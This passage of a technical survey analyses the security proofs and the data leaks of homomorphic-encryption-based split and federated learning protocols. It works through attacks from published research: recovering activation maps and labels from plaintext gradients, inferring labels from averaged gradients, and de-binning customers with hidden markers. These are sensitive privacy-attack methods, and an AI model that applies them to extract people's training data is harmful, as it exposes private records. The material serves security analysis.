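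As described, the simulator replaces too much, including weight ciphertexts that the server can check. In CURE's setup algorithm, the server draws and encrypts the starting weights, so it knows what those ciphertexts contain. It then computes every later weight ciphertext from ciphertexts it already holds. If a simulated view contained unrelated values in place of the weights, the server could detect the substitution by repeating its computation and comparing the results.

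The proof is easy to repair. The simulator should draw the starting weights as the server does, substitute encrypted junk only for what the client sends, and run the server's computation on the result. The functionality should accept the starting weights from the server instead of drawing them. None of this weakens the claim about the labels, and Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues call their proof a sketch. But it is a good reason to compare a functionality with the algorithm line by line.

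A second mismatch is that the functionality sends the client one output per epoch, whereas the algorithm sends one per batch. This is harmless in CURE, which trusts its client, but in a protocol that doesn't, the same error could understate what a party sees.

### Replacing ciphertexts one at a time

The IND-CPA game has a single challenge ciphertext, but CURE's client sends a great many. A hybrid argument bridges the gap. It sets up a series of imaginary views, called hybrids, that lead from the real view to the simulated one and change one ciphertext at each step. With three ciphertexts and an invented test that tries to recognise real views, the series might look like this:

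| View | First ciphertext | Second | Third | Probability that the test outputs "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Real | Real | 0.80 |
| Hybrid 1 | Real | Real | Junk | 0.74 |
| Hybrid 2 | Real | Junk | Junk | 0.71 |
| Simulated | Junk | Junk | Junk | 0.50 |

The test separates the real view from the simulated one by 0.30. This gap is the sum of three steps, so at least one must contribute 0.10 or more. Here the steps contribute 0.06, 0.03 and 0.21. The views on either side of the 0.21 step differ in one ciphertext, so the test can help a player win the IND-CPA game. The player submits the real value and a junk value as the two messages, puts the challenge ciphertext in the position where the views differ, fills in the other positions and runs the test.

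Let M be the number of ciphertexts, and let ε be the largest gap that any efficient test can achieve on a single ciphertext. Then

|Pr[test outputs "real" on the real view] − Pr[test outputs "real" on the simulated view]| ≤ M · ε

In the sketch by Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues, the player picks a position at random, so it doesn't need to know which step is the large one. This gives it the average gap, which is the total gap divided by M.

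The player has to fill in the other positions without the secret key, using only the public key. Before the challenge position it needs real gradients, which it can compute by running the training in plaintext, because the guarantee has to hold for any dataset, including one the player knows. Every position after the challenge holds junk, so nothing later depends on what the challenge ciphertext contains. This order suits CURE, where every gradient depends on the ones before it.

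The proof sketch still doesn't account for the CKKS error. The real client computes each gradient from a decrypted value that includes this error, and the player can't reproduce it because it depends on the secret key. Strictly speaking, CURE's client encrypts values that depend slightly on its own key, and the IND-CPA game doesn't cover such messages. It is hard to see how a semi-honest server could exploit this, but a full proof would need an extra argument or assumption.

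Some numbers show how much the factor M matters. One of CURE's test datasets is MNIST, with 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Suppose the client sends one encrypted gradient per image and trains for ten epochs, so that M = 600,000. On a common reading of "128-bit security", an attacker who performs 2⁸⁰ operations achieves an ε of at most 2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸. The bound is then

600,000 · 2⁻⁴⁸ ≈ 2 · 10⁻⁹

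Encrypting the images too adds only 60,000 ciphertexts, because the 784 pixels of an image fit into one ciphertext. With 100-bit security, however, the same attacker's ε could be 2⁻²⁰, and the bound would rise to 0.57. The proof would then give little assurance, although this wouldn't mean an attack exists. Papers usually give no figure beyond the word "negligible", so it is worth multiplying ε by the actual number of ciphertexts.

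### What CURE's theorem leaves out

The theorem depends on several conditions, and some properties that a user might expect lie outside it:

- The server must follow the protocol, and the client must be honest. The proof has no simulator for the client's view.
- The server must never see a decrypted value, or anything that depends on one. The functionality runs for a number of epochs fixed in advance. A client that stops training when its loss stops falling would give the server some information about the labels through the stopping time. Handing over the trained server layers in plaintext would reveal much more.
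- Correctness is missing from the proof. Realising a functionality normally also means that the honest party gets the right output, but the proof deals only with the server's view. Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues support correctness by experiment instead. Over three epochs their encrypted and plaintext vectors differed by less than 10⁻⁶, with a server that computed honestly.
- The theorem ends with training, so it covers neither the finished model's predictions nor a backdoor.

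Even so, this is more than the field had before. Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues observe that earlier systems combining split learning with HE had no formal security definition or proof. To assess such a system, the reader has to write the missing functionality and list every value the server receives in plaintext as an output to the server. If that list includes something the paper claims to protect, the claim cannot be proved.

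### HE-OFT: declared leakage and colluding parties

HE-OFT's functionality is more elaborate. It trains on every client's data and stores two candidates for the shared head, one to use with the clients' private add-ons and one to use without them. It reveals which candidate scores better but never sends either head to anyone. Each client can then make up to Q queries and gets one label for each.

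Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü also list what the protocol leaks. The list, L, contains the public parameters, each client's number of samples, the announced choice, and the completion of each step, including which client made each query. The simulator receives L as input, so the theorem does not protect anything on it.

The adversary is stronger than in CURE. It controls the server together with as many as t − 1 clients, where t is the size of the quorum that can decrypt. All of them follow the protocol but pool what they see. The definition requires a simulator S with

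view(D₁, …, D_N) ≈ S(L, corrupted clients' datasets, corrupted clients' answers)

where D₁ to D_N are the datasets and ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. The simulator gets the answers because the real clients get them too, and a definition that withheld them would be impossible to satisfy. This has a price. The theorem remains true even if Q is large enough for a client to build a good copy of the head from the labels it receives.

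HE-OFT's simulator encrypts zeros in place of everything the honest clients upload, and it carries out the server's additions and multiplications itself, which is the step that CURE's sketch lacks. It also has to imitate the honest clients' contributions whenever the clients jointly decrypt a value, convert a label to one client's key, or refresh an exhausted ciphertext. The proof gets from the real view to the simulated one in three stages:

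1. It replaces the honest clients' messages in every joint procedure with the output of that procedure's own simulator. *Invoking Semi-Honest 2PC Simulators*, a set of university notes, shows the same move for two parties: one subprotocol's messages come from its simulator, and the rest runs as before.
2. It replaces the labels encrypted for honest clients with encryptions of zero.
3. It replaces the M ciphertexts under the shared key with encryptions of zero, one at a time, much as in CURE.

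The first stage has to come before the third because the player of the IND-CPA game in the third stage doesn't have the honest clients' shares of the key. Without them, it couldn't produce those clients' real contributions to the decryption of a ciphertext that depends on its challenge, so the proof must already have removed those contributions.

Adding up the stages gives the bound

K · ε_sub + N · Q · ε′_cpa + M · ε_cpa

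K is the number of joint procedures, N the number of clients, and ε_sub the error from simulating one procedure. The other two terms use the IND-CPA advantage against a single client's key and against the shared key. The joint procedures are two refreshes and one decryption in total, plus one key conversion for each answered query. With ten clients and 1,300 queries each, roughly the most that Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü would allow on a four-class news task, K is 13,003. For training, the ten clients upload only 30 to 110 ciphertexts in total, depending on the number of classes.

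The first term is the weak point. Each client adds smudging noise to its contribution, because the noise already in the ciphertext depends on private data. The simulator doesn't know the ciphertext's noise, so its imitation works only if the smudging noise is large enough to drown it. For one procedure, the error in the imitation is at most

n · B / σ

where n is the number of coefficients in the ciphertext, B the largest noise in any of them, and σ the standard deviation of the smudging noise. The quantity that this formula bounds can never exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is empty. In the implementation that Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü measured, n is 32,768 and the smudging noise is several orders of magnitude smaller than the ciphertext's noise. The bound is therefore far above 1.

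They admit this. Their theorem does not cover the configuration they timed, and at their scaling factor the smudging noise that the underlying scheme requires would make the answer unusable. Adding enough noise while keeping the answer usable would take a larger scaling factor and modulus, which would change all the reported performance figures. An attacker can exploit this gap with repeated queries to attack the key.

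Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü are equally explicit about circular security, an assumption that most papers leave unstated. A server that multiplies and rotates ciphertexts needs evaluation keys, which contain encryptions of the secret key, or of values computed from it, under that same key. Circular security is the assumption that publishing these encryptions is safe. The basic IND-CPA game doesn't cover them, because the adversary chooses the messages and can't choose a secret key it doesn't know. HE-OFT's version of the game gives the adversary all the evaluation keys, including those for bootstrapping. Security in this game is a standard assumption for CKKS, but it doesn't follow from the hardness of ring learning with errors. CURE's server also needs evaluation keys, so "IND-CPA" in CURE's theorem must include the same assumption.

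A second theorem covers up to t − 1 clients that deviate arbitrarily from the protocol, provided the server is honest. Neither theorem covers a dishonest server. The second guarantees the privacy of the honest clients' data but not the correctness of the result. Its proof also depends on conditions that the theorem doesn't state. For example, every upload from a dishonest client must encrypt a value that the client knows, and must not contain excessive noise. Clients could demonstrate this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but HE-OFT doesn't include them.

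### A short proof of a narrow claim

A proof can be shorter if its claim is modest. In pFedCKKS, all clients share one secret key, and the server averages their encrypted updates. Saengtong and colleagues prove a single lemma, that a semi-honest server learns nothing about a client's uploaded update beyond a stated list of leaked facts.

Game-based proofs need no ideal functionality or simulator. Suppose a server could tell whether an upload contained update A or update B, where both have the same length and the same leakage. An attacker in the IND-CPA game could then submit A and B as its two messages, pass the challenge ciphertext to the server as the client's upload, and give the server's guess as its own. The attacker would win whenever the server was right, so no such server exists if CKKS is IND-CPA secure.

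The questions in this table apply to any proof about encrypted training. The right-hand column answers them for pFedCKKS.

| Question | pFedCKKS |
|---|---|
| Who is the adversary, and does it follow the protocol? | The server alone, and it does |
| Who has to be honest? | Every client, and whoever generates the keys |
| What may the adversary learn? | Who takes part, sample counts, model size, ciphertext sizes, CKKS parameters |
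| What does the proof hide? | The content of one client's upload |
| Does the adversary ever see a decrypted value? | No, by assumption |
| What does the proof assume about the encryption? | IND-CPA security, with the evaluation key public |
| How many ciphertexts does the proof count? | One |
| Does it cover correctness or the finished model? | No |

The answer about the number of ciphertexts needs correcting for a real system. The network that Saengtong and colleagues trained on handwritten characters has 6.6 million parameters, and each ciphertext in their setup holds 4,096 numbers. One update therefore fills about 1,600 ciphertexts, and three clients training for 20 rounds send about 97,000. A hybrid argument extends the lemma to all of them but multiplies ε by about 97,000.

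The extension has to replace the last round's uploads with junk first and work backwards, as in CURE. The order matters because, after the server averages the challenge ciphertext with the other uploads, the clients decrypt the average and continue training from it. Their next uploads therefore depend on whether the challenge contained A or B. The player doesn't know which, so it can't produce those uploads. The lemma's proof doesn't cover later rounds.

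Saengtong and colleagues conclude that pFedCKKS protects the training data under their threat model. This is reasonable for the server but doesn't extend to the clients, who all decrypt the average in every round, and the lemma doesn't limit what the average reveals. Saengtong and colleagues also set IND-CPA-D aside because their server never receives decrypted results, but other researchers dispute this position for systems of this kind.

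The security proof relies on an assumption that could be avoided. It derives the IND-CPA security of CKKS from ring learning with errors, but the server also receives an evaluation key, which requires assuming circular security as well. A server that only adds ciphertexts and multiplies them by known constants does not need that key. If the leader withheld it, the lemma would depend on ring learning with errors alone.

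## Looking for gradients that travel unencrypted

A protocol can encrypt everything the client sends in the forward pass and still expose the same information in the backward pass. The clearest example is the U-shaped protocol in *Split Ways* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023), an early system that combined split learning with HE but had no security proof.

### Encrypted forward, plaintext backward

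Khan and colleagues trained a network to classify heartbeats from MIT-BIH, a collection of electrocardiogram recordings. Their version of the data has 26,490 heartbeats in five classes, with 128 measurements per heartbeat. The client runs two convolutional layers, which turn each heartbeat into an activation map of 256 numbers. The server then applies a single linear layer with five outputs, one per class, and the client turns these outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. The server's part is small because computing on ciphertexts is slow and nonlinear functions are difficult to evaluate under encryption.

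Training repeats four steps for each batch:

1. The client computes the activation maps A, encrypts them with CKKS and sends them to the server.
2. The server computes the encrypted output Z = AW + b from its plaintext weights W and bias b, and returns it.
3. The client decrypts Z and computes the loss ℓ. It then computes the output gradient D = ∂ℓ/∂Z and the weight gradient G = ∂ℓ/∂W, and sends both in plaintext.
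4. The server uses them to update W and b, and returns ∂ℓ/∂A so that the client can update its own layers.

The server could compute an encrypted G itself from D and the encrypted activation maps. But its weights would then become ciphertexts at the first update, and each further batch would add encrypted multiplications. The client avoids this by sending G in plaintext. Khan and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that this "leads to a privacy leakage of the activation maps", yet in their abstract they describe the privacy of the training data as preserved.

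### Solving for the activation map

For a single heartbeat, each entry of the weight gradient is one activation multiplied by one entry of the output gradient. Suppose there are three classes and only two activations, (1, 2), and the output gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). The client then sends these nine numbers:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output gradient | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
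| Weight gradient, first activation | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Weight gradient, second activation | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |

The server divides the two weight gradients for class 1 by 0.2 and gets (1, 2), the activation map that the client had encrypted. The other two classes give the same answer.

The same three researchers described this leak in a second paper, Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023), in *Split Without a Leak*. With a batch of n heartbeats, the weight gradient is a sum over the batch:

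G = AᵀD

D has one row per heartbeat and one column per class. If D is square and invertible, the server can compute Aᵀ = GD⁻¹. Nguyen and colleagues therefore let the server request batches of five heartbeats, which makes D square because there are five classes.

In fact, a batch of five is one too large for a unique solution. The predicted probabilities add up to one, and the client subtracts one for the true class, so every row of D adds up to zero, as 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.3 does. One column of D can therefore be calculated from the others, so a five-by-five D has no exact inverse. A computer may still return one, but only because of rounding errors. With m classes, the solution is unique for batches of up to m − 1 if the output gradients in the batch are linearly independent. If two heartbeats have nearly proportional output gradients, the solution is still unique but very sensitive to rounding.

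For five classes the limit is four, which is the batch size Khan and colleagues used. The server can therefore recover the activation maps while following the original protocol exactly. With larger batches it has fewer independent equations than unknowns, but it still obtains up to four different weighted sums of the activation maps in each batch.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack with batches of five. The reconstructed activation map looked very similar to the real one, and three of its eight segments resembled the client's heartbeat. They compared the curves by eye and reported no error figure. Batches of four should produce a cleaner reconstruction, since the equations then have a unique solution. Recovering the activation map is close to recovering the data, because some channels of this network trace the original heartbeat almost exactly.

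Sending the output gradient in plaintext defeats the purpose of the U shape, because the gradient also reveals the label. Its only negative entry is the one for the true class, here class 2. Adding one to that entry gives the predicted probabilities, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3).

Two later papers repeat the protocol. *Love or Hate?* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a larger heartbeat dataset, PTB-XL, and leaves out the warning about the leak. *A More Secure Split* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023) adds signatures, timestamps and a security proof "under the malicious threat model". In this version the client encrypts the gradients, but with ordinary public-key encryption that the server can decrypt. The adversary in the proof is an outsider on the network who colludes with neither party, so the proof does not cover what the server learns. A table listing each message and who holds its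 key would show that the server can read the gradients.

### The repair and what it leaves exposed

Nguyen and colleagues repaired the protocol by having the client keep G to itself. The backward pass now works as follows:

1. The client sends only the output gradient D, in plaintext.
2. The server multiplies D by the encrypted activation maps to get an encrypted G, and subtracts η · G from its weights. The updated weights are therefore encrypted.
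3. The server adds a fixed mask R to the encrypted weights and sends them to the client. Without this step, the ciphertexts would run out of levels after a few batches.
4. The client decrypts W + R and returns it in plaintext.
5. The server subtracts R and starts the next batch with plaintext weights.

The mask hides the weights from the client, but the server sees them both before and after each update. It also knows the learning rate η, so it can compute

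G = (W_before − W_after) / η

This is the message that the repair removed. The server also still has D, so it can solve for the activation maps as before, without deviating from the protocol. The formula applies to the repaired protocol because its server uses plain gradient descent.

Nguyen and colleagues don't consider this calculation, and the CKKS error may interfere with it. Their learning rate is 0.001, so dividing by η multiplies any error in the decrypted weights by 1,000. An error of 0.001 in a weight would become an error of 1 in the gradient, large enough to obscure values like those in the example, but an error of one millionth would hardly matter. More precise encryption parameters, which should help accuracy, would therefore also help the server. Testing the calculation on the published code would show whether it works for any given parameters.

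The labels remain exposed in any case, because the client still sends D in plaintext. The predicted probabilities also give the server some information about the activation map a of each heartbeat. For any two classes i and j,

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = a · (wᵢ − wⱼ) + bᵢ − bⱼ

where wᵢ holds the server's weights for class i. Apart from the CKKS error, this gives four independent equations for 256 unknowns. That isn't enough to reconstruct a heartbeat, but it is more than a server should get from an encrypted activation map.

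Moving more of the last layers to the client would probably not protect the labels. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (2024) examines a language model trained to tell positive from negative sentences, with the labels and the final layer on the client. The paper reports that the gradients the client sends form clusters by label, which a simple clustering algorithm could separate. The attacker would then only have to work out which label each cluster represents.

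A malicious server could do much more, because in step 4 the client decrypts whatever the server sends in place of the weights. The server could add a mask to an encrypted activation map and send it, and the client would return it decrypted. Nguyen and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model by assuming a semi-honest server. The returned decryptions could also put a CKKS key at risk.

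To close the leaks, a protocol must keep both D and the updated weights from the server. Kanpak and colleagues do this in CURE by encrypting both. *Split Happens* (2025) replaces the single server with two, which receive activation maps and gradients only under random masks. Its security argument assumes that at most one server is corrupt. *TL++* (2026), a split-learning system in which the clients hand over their labels, leaves a U-shaped version to future work, partly because its designers would have to choose between revealing the output gradients and splitting them into secret shares.

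### Accuracy and speed on heartbeat data

Nguyen and colleagues report that their repaired protocol trains about 6 times faster than the original on MIT-BIH and needs almost 160 times less communication. The table gives the underlying time and communication per epoch for batches of four.

| Protocol | Test accuracy | Training time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split learning in plaintext | 88.06% | 8.56 s | 0.033 Gb |
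| Original, most accurate setting | 85.41% | 14,946 s | 4,490 Gb |
| Original, slowest setting | 85.31% | 50,318 s | 37,840 Gb |
| Repaired | 83.49% | 8,101 s | 240 Gb |

At its most accurate setting, the original protocol loses 2.65 percentage points of accuracy to encryption. The factors of 6 and 160 compare the repaired protocol with the original's slowest setting. Compared with the most accurate setting, which is much faster than the slowest, the repaired protocol takes a little over half the time, needs about 19 times less communication and is 1.92 points less accurate. Much of the gain comes from packing more numbers into each ciphertext, so it isn't evidence that closing the leak reduces training time or communication.

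The results on PTB-XL are less favourable. The repaired protocol reached 58.71% accuracy, compared with 65.42% for the original and 67.68% in plaintext. It took 1.4 times as long as the original but needed 44 times less communication.

Larger batches would make the activation maps harder to recover, but they reduce accuracy. On MIT-BIH, the repaired protocol's accuracy fell to 78.01% with batches of eight and 62.08% with batches of 64. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to noise that builds up when more examples share the ciphertexts.

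### Encrypting only part of the gradient

In the U-shaped protocol, a whole gradient travels in plaintext. Some federated learning systems encrypt only part of each gradient to save work, which is called selective encryption. HE can increase communication and computation by a factor of 10 to 100, according to *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The client scores every entry of its gradient or update, encrypts those with the highest scores and sends the rest in plaintext, along with a mask that marks the encrypted positions. The server adds up the encrypted and plaintext parts separately.

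The protection depends on the score. Gu and colleagues compare four:

- Sensitivity measures how strongly a gradient entry reacts to a small change in the training example.
- Product significance multiplies the gradient entry by the corresponding weight.
- Gradient magnitude is the absolute value of the entry.
- Weight magnitude is the absolute value of the corresponding weight.

The last two require no extra computation, because the client already has the numbers. Sensitivity can be very slow to compute. FedML-HE, an encrypted federated learning system, measures it by how each gradient entry changes with the labels. *SenseCrypt* reports that this took more than four hours for 50,000 parameters, whereas two alternative scores took under 0.1 seconds. Gu and colleagues define sensitivity with respect to the inputs instead, so results for one version don't necessarily apply to the other.

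Small entries left in plaintext can reveal as much as large ones. Suppose the nine numbers in the earlier table come from the first layer of a network, so that (1, 2) is the private input and the top row is the bias gradient. A client that selects by magnitude might encrypt the four largest entries, −1.0, 0.6 and the two entries of −0.5. The whole column for class 1 is still in plaintext, which is enough for an attacker to recover the input (1, 2) by dividing 0.2 and 0.4 by the bias gradient, 0.2. The attacker can also fill in the encrypted entries. The bias gradients sum to zero, so the missing one must be −0.5, and multiplying it by the input gives the rest of that column.

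The mask can also reveal the true class. In the output layer, the bias gradient for the true class is as large as those for all other classes combined, so selecting entries by magnitude tends to encrypt that class first. In the example, three of the four encrypted entries belong to class 2, the true class, and the server can see this from the mask without decrypting anything. Both leaks are clearest when the client computes the gradient on a single training example, and become less clear with larger batches.

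Gu and colleagues use a lower bound on the attacker's error to justify scoring entries by magnitude. The bound grows with the distance between the true gradient and the gradient of the attacker's reconstruction. Their argument assumes that the reconstruction produces random values at the encrypted positions. But an attacker who recovers the input from the plaintext entries can compute the encrypted ones exactly, as in the example, which makes the bound zero. The argument may be a reasonable way to rank entries, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

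Their experiments are more informative. They attacked gradients computed on single examples and assumed that the attacker knew the labels. Inverting Gradients, which targets images, and LAMP, which targets text, both use the kind of search common in gradient inversion. DAGER recovers text by exact algebra. The table gives the smallest share of entries the client could encrypt and still reach a chosen level of protection. For text, this level was a word overlap of at most 0.2 between the original and the reconstruction.

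| Model, data and attack | Sensitivity | Product significance | Gradient magnitude | Weight magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, images, Inverting Gradients | 30% | 20% | 20% | Not reached |
| Convolutional network, images, Inverting Gradients | 30% | 30% | 20% | Not reached |
| BERT, CoLA sentences, LAMP | Not reached | 60% | 40% | Not reached |
| GPT-2, CoLA sentences, LAMP | Not reached | 50% | 10% | Not reached |
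| GPT-2, SST-2 sentences, LAMP | 60% | 30% | 10% | Not reached |
| GPT-2, CoLA sentences, DAGER | 0.5% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 sentences, DAGER | 0.2% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

Choosing which gradient entries to encrypt by gradient magnitude works best overall, but the share that must be encrypted ranges from 1% to 40%. Choosing by weight magnitude requires the least encryption to stop DAGER but doesn't protect against LAMP, and a client can't control which attack the server runs. Picking layers by intuition also fails. When Gu and colleagues encrypted only GPT-2's attention layers, which contain 23% of the entries, LAMP still reconstructed text with a word overlap of 0.71.

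These percentages are averages over ten images, or over five or ten sentences per dataset, and Gu and colleagues note that protection varied widely between samples. An average can meet the target while some records remain readable. The tests also used existing attacks, none of them designed for the entries that a particular score leaves exposed.

Huang and colleagues tried to replace such tests with a theorem. They add random noise to the plaintext entries and prove that the attacker's expected squared error E satisfies

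E ≥ k / (P(1 − z) · s / σ² + λ)

Here k is the number of values in the input, P the number of model parameters, z the encrypted share and σ² the variance of the noise. The term s measures how strongly the most exposed plaintext entry depends on the input, and λ reflects what the attacker knows about the data in advance. Encrypting more entries raises the bound, but without noise the bound falls to zero no matter how much is encrypted, as long as some exposed entry depends on the input.

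Training tolerates very little noise. Huang and colleagues found that a standard deviation of 0.001 already slowed learning noticeably, and they settled on 10⁻⁶. For ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million parameters, encrypting 90% leaves about 1.1 million entries in plaintext, and dividing this number by σ² makes the bound's denominator roughly 10¹⁸. The bound therefore stays low up to 90% encryption, both for ResNet-18 and for the smaller MobileNetV3. This means that the theorem gives these models almost no guarantee, not that an attack succeeds. In the experiments, the attacker's error did grow with the encrypted share.

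More recent systems haven't resolved this. *HADES* (2026) encrypts a chosen number of features obtained by principal component analysis. In a test with the iDLG attack from 2020, the attacker reconstructed every image perfectly when no features were encrypted, and did almost as badly as possible on two image datasets when 256 features were encrypted. The result is encouraging but covers only one, fairly old attack.

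*SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026) combines selective encryption with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what an update reveals about any one example. Clients encrypt the entries of the model update whose magnitude exceeds a threshold, and send the rest in plaintext with a public mask. With the paper's settings, the threshold is about 1.45, equal to the standard deviation of the noise. But the algorithm applies this threshold to the update, which is the noisy gradient multiplied by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the client would encrypt an entry only if its noisy gradient exceeded about 145 in magnitude, so it might encrypt nothing. Gül and colleagues report neither the learning rate nor the share of entries encrypted.

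They also didn't try to reconstruct any training data. Their interception test measures whether the model stays accurate when an attacker tampers with updates, not what the plaintext entries reveal. Selective encryption didn't save time either. Without differential privacy, training took 1,254 seconds with selective encryption and 1,238 seconds with every entry encrypted, because computing the mask and handling two streams of data offset the time saved by encrypting fewer entries. In that system, full encryption would have hidden the whole update from the server without taking longer.

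## Measuring what the decrypted results reveal

Encrypting every gradient would close the leaks in the U-shaped protocol, but someone still has to decrypt a result, because a model is useless if nobody can read or query it. HE protects a value only while it stays encrypted, so every row marked with a dagger in the message tables marks a disclosure, whether of a gradient, a sum, a whole model or a single label. A simulation proof doesn't show how harmful the disclosure is, because the ideal functionality outputs the same value. An assessor has to determine what the recipient could infer from the value, given everything else the recipient knows. Separately, decrypted CKKS values can put the key at risk.

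### Labels from an averaged gradient

In the vertical protocol with a third party, a passive party decrypts only its own gradient, averaged over a batch, and never sees the gradient for an individual customer. Liu, Zou and colleagues showed in 2021 that these averages reveal the labels, although many designers had presumed they were safe to share.

The calculation is the attack on the U-shaped protocol in reverse. For the last layer of the passive party's network, the averaged gradient over a batch of n customers is

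G = AᵀD / n

A has one row of features per customer, and D has one row of output gradients per customer, with a column for each class. In split learning, the server knew G and D and solved for A. The passive party computed A itself, so it knows G and A and can solve for D. The negative entry in each row of D then marks that customer's true class.

Suppose a bank knows which customers defaulted on a loan, and an online shop contributes two features per customer. In a batch of two, the shop's features are (1, 2) for one customer and (3, 1) for the other. After decryption, the shop holds the averaged gradient for the "defaulted" output, which is 0.1 for the first feature and −0.3 for the second. If d₁ and d₂ are the customers' unknown output gradients, then

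(1 · d₁ + 3 · d₂) / 2 = 0.1

(2 · d₁ + 1 · d₂) / 2 = −0.3

The only solution is d₁ = −0.4 and d₂ = 0.2. The customer with features (1, 2) defaulted and the other one did not.

In general, each feature supplies one equation and each customer adds one unknown, separately for every class. The solution is unique if the rows of A are linearly independent, in other words if the batch is no larger than the rank of A. It is then

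D = n · (AAᵀ)⁻¹AG

Liu, Zou and colleagues also state the condition more loosely, as a batch no larger than the number of features, but that isn't quite enough. If both customers had the features (1, 2), the shop could work out only d₁ + d₂.

With larger batches the solution is no longer unique, but the attacker needs only the signs in D, and it knows that each row sums to zero and has exactly one negative entry. For this case, Liu, Zou and colleagues used the kind of search common in gradient inversion, except that the attacker searches for the labels and the active party's outputs instead of the private inputs. They tested this on small photographs cut in half, with each party holding one half.

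| Batch size | Labels recovered, CIFAR-10 | Labels recovered, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |

Earlier attacks that started with 12 labelled examples per class recovered at most 74.8% on CIFAR-10.

All the percentages in the table come from the search. The network in this comparison was ResNet-20, whose last layer has 64 input features in the standard design, so even the smallest batch was too large for the formula. The formula uses only the last layer, but the passive party also receives gradients for its earlier layers. These are weighted sums of the same unknown output gradients, with weights it can compute. They provide many more equations, which probably helps explain why the search did so well. An assessor shouldn't assume that a batch is safe because it is larger than the width of the last layer.

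The attacker in these tests is a single passive party that follows the protocol. It needs its own data, its own network and its averaged gradient in plaintext, but no labelled examples or help from the third party. The attack depends on how the active party combines the outputs, which in these tests is by summing them and applying softmax. If the active party had trainable layers of its own, the signs of the gradients it returns would no longer directly reveal the labels.

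Liu, Zou and colleagues defend against their attack by having the active party train on disguised labels, which a small autoencoder produces and later converts back. This blocked the attack with little loss of accuracy, but they warn that it does not stop an attacker who has some real labels. Inferred labels could also help an attacker plant a backdoor, although the backdoor attack they tested needs only a few known examples of the target class. A protocol can avoid leaking labels this way by never decrypting the passive party's gradient, as CURE does for its server, but the party's weights are then encrypted too.

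### Taking products and sums apart

Attacks can target features as well as labels. In *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a passive party's features in FATE, an open-source framework from the Chinese bank WeBank.

Their reverse multiplication attack applies to logistic regression with a coordinator that holds the key. For each customer, the passive party sends the active party an encrypted product of its weights and features, u = w · x. The active party colludes with the coordinator, who decrypts it. One product isn't enough to find x, but the same customer returns in the next epoch, after the weights have changed:

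u_new − u_old = (w_new − w_old) · x

The coordinator knows the change in the weights because it decrypted the gradients that caused it. Each epoch therefore adds an equation in which only the customer's features, x, are unknown, and the coordinator needs ten independent equations to recover ten features.

Weng and colleagues collected equations over 100 epochs. On a dataset of 30,000 credit customers and one of vehicle silhouettes, they obtained enough independent equations to recover all of the passive party's data when batches were smaller than 500. They did not obtain enough on a breast cancer dataset, and they suspect this is because it has too many features for its few samples. Because the result varies with the dataset, it is hard to predict from the protocol alone whether the attack will succeed.

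The attack requires help from the coordinator, which holds the key, but Weng and colleagues point out that one of the participants usually runs the coordinator for convenience. In the protocol that Yang and colleagues described, the passive party masks its gradient before the coordinator decrypts it, so the coordinator doesn't learn how the weights changed. Weng and colleagues describe a version without this mask. Adding it would prevent this calculation, although the colluding parties could still read u for every customer.

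The reverse sum attack needs no collusion. It targets SecureBoost, which trains decision trees the same way as the XGBoost system described earlier. The passive party groups customers into bins with similar values of a feature such as age, then sums the encrypted gradients in each bin. The active party holds the key and decrypts these sums. It should learn only the totals, but it can hide a marker number in the unused low-order digits of each gradient.

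Suppose four customers have the gradients 0.20, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30. The active party encrypts these numbers instead:

| Customer | Gradient | Marker | Encrypted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0001 | 0.200001 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0010 | 0.400010 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0100 | 0.100100 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1000 | 0.301000 |

If the sum for one age bin decrypts to 0.501001, the last four digits show that the bin contains customers 1 and 4. Training is almost unaffected because the gradients have barely changed.

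In FATE, a gradient takes up 64 bits of the 1,024-bit number that Paillier encrypts, and the other 960 are normally zeros, which leaves room for markers. A large dataset has too many customers for each to have their own position, so Weng and colleagues let groups of customers share a position and added random values to tell them apart. In one of their most reliable settings on the credit data, they marked 1,860 customers and placed every one in the correct bin for all ten features. When they marked about 11,500, they placed only 5% to 19% correctly.

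The attack reveals which bin a customer's value falls into, but not the exact value. A model trained on the stolen bins matched the original model's accuracy of 81.23%, which Weng and colleagues cite as evidence that the bins are commercially valuable. This is weak evidence because, by their count, 25,000 of the 30,000 customers belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be right about 83% of the time.

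Weng and colleagues call their attacker, the active party, semi-honest, but it departs from the protocol by adding markers to the gradients before encrypting them, so a security proof for semi-honest parties doesn't cover this attack. The passive party can't see the markers, but it could probably scramble them by adding a random number to the low-order digits of each encrypted sum. The attacker would then have to move the markers into higher digits, where they would distort the training. Even without markers, a bin with a single customer can identify that customer, because the sum is that customer's gradient.

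### Subtracting the colluders' contributions

In federated averaging with two clients, each can work out the other's weights from the average. In a larger group, all clients except client j can do the same to client j by pooling their weights. If nᵢ is the number of samples of client i, n the total and w the average, they can compute

w_j = (n · w − Σ_{i≠j} nᵢ · wᵢ) / n_j

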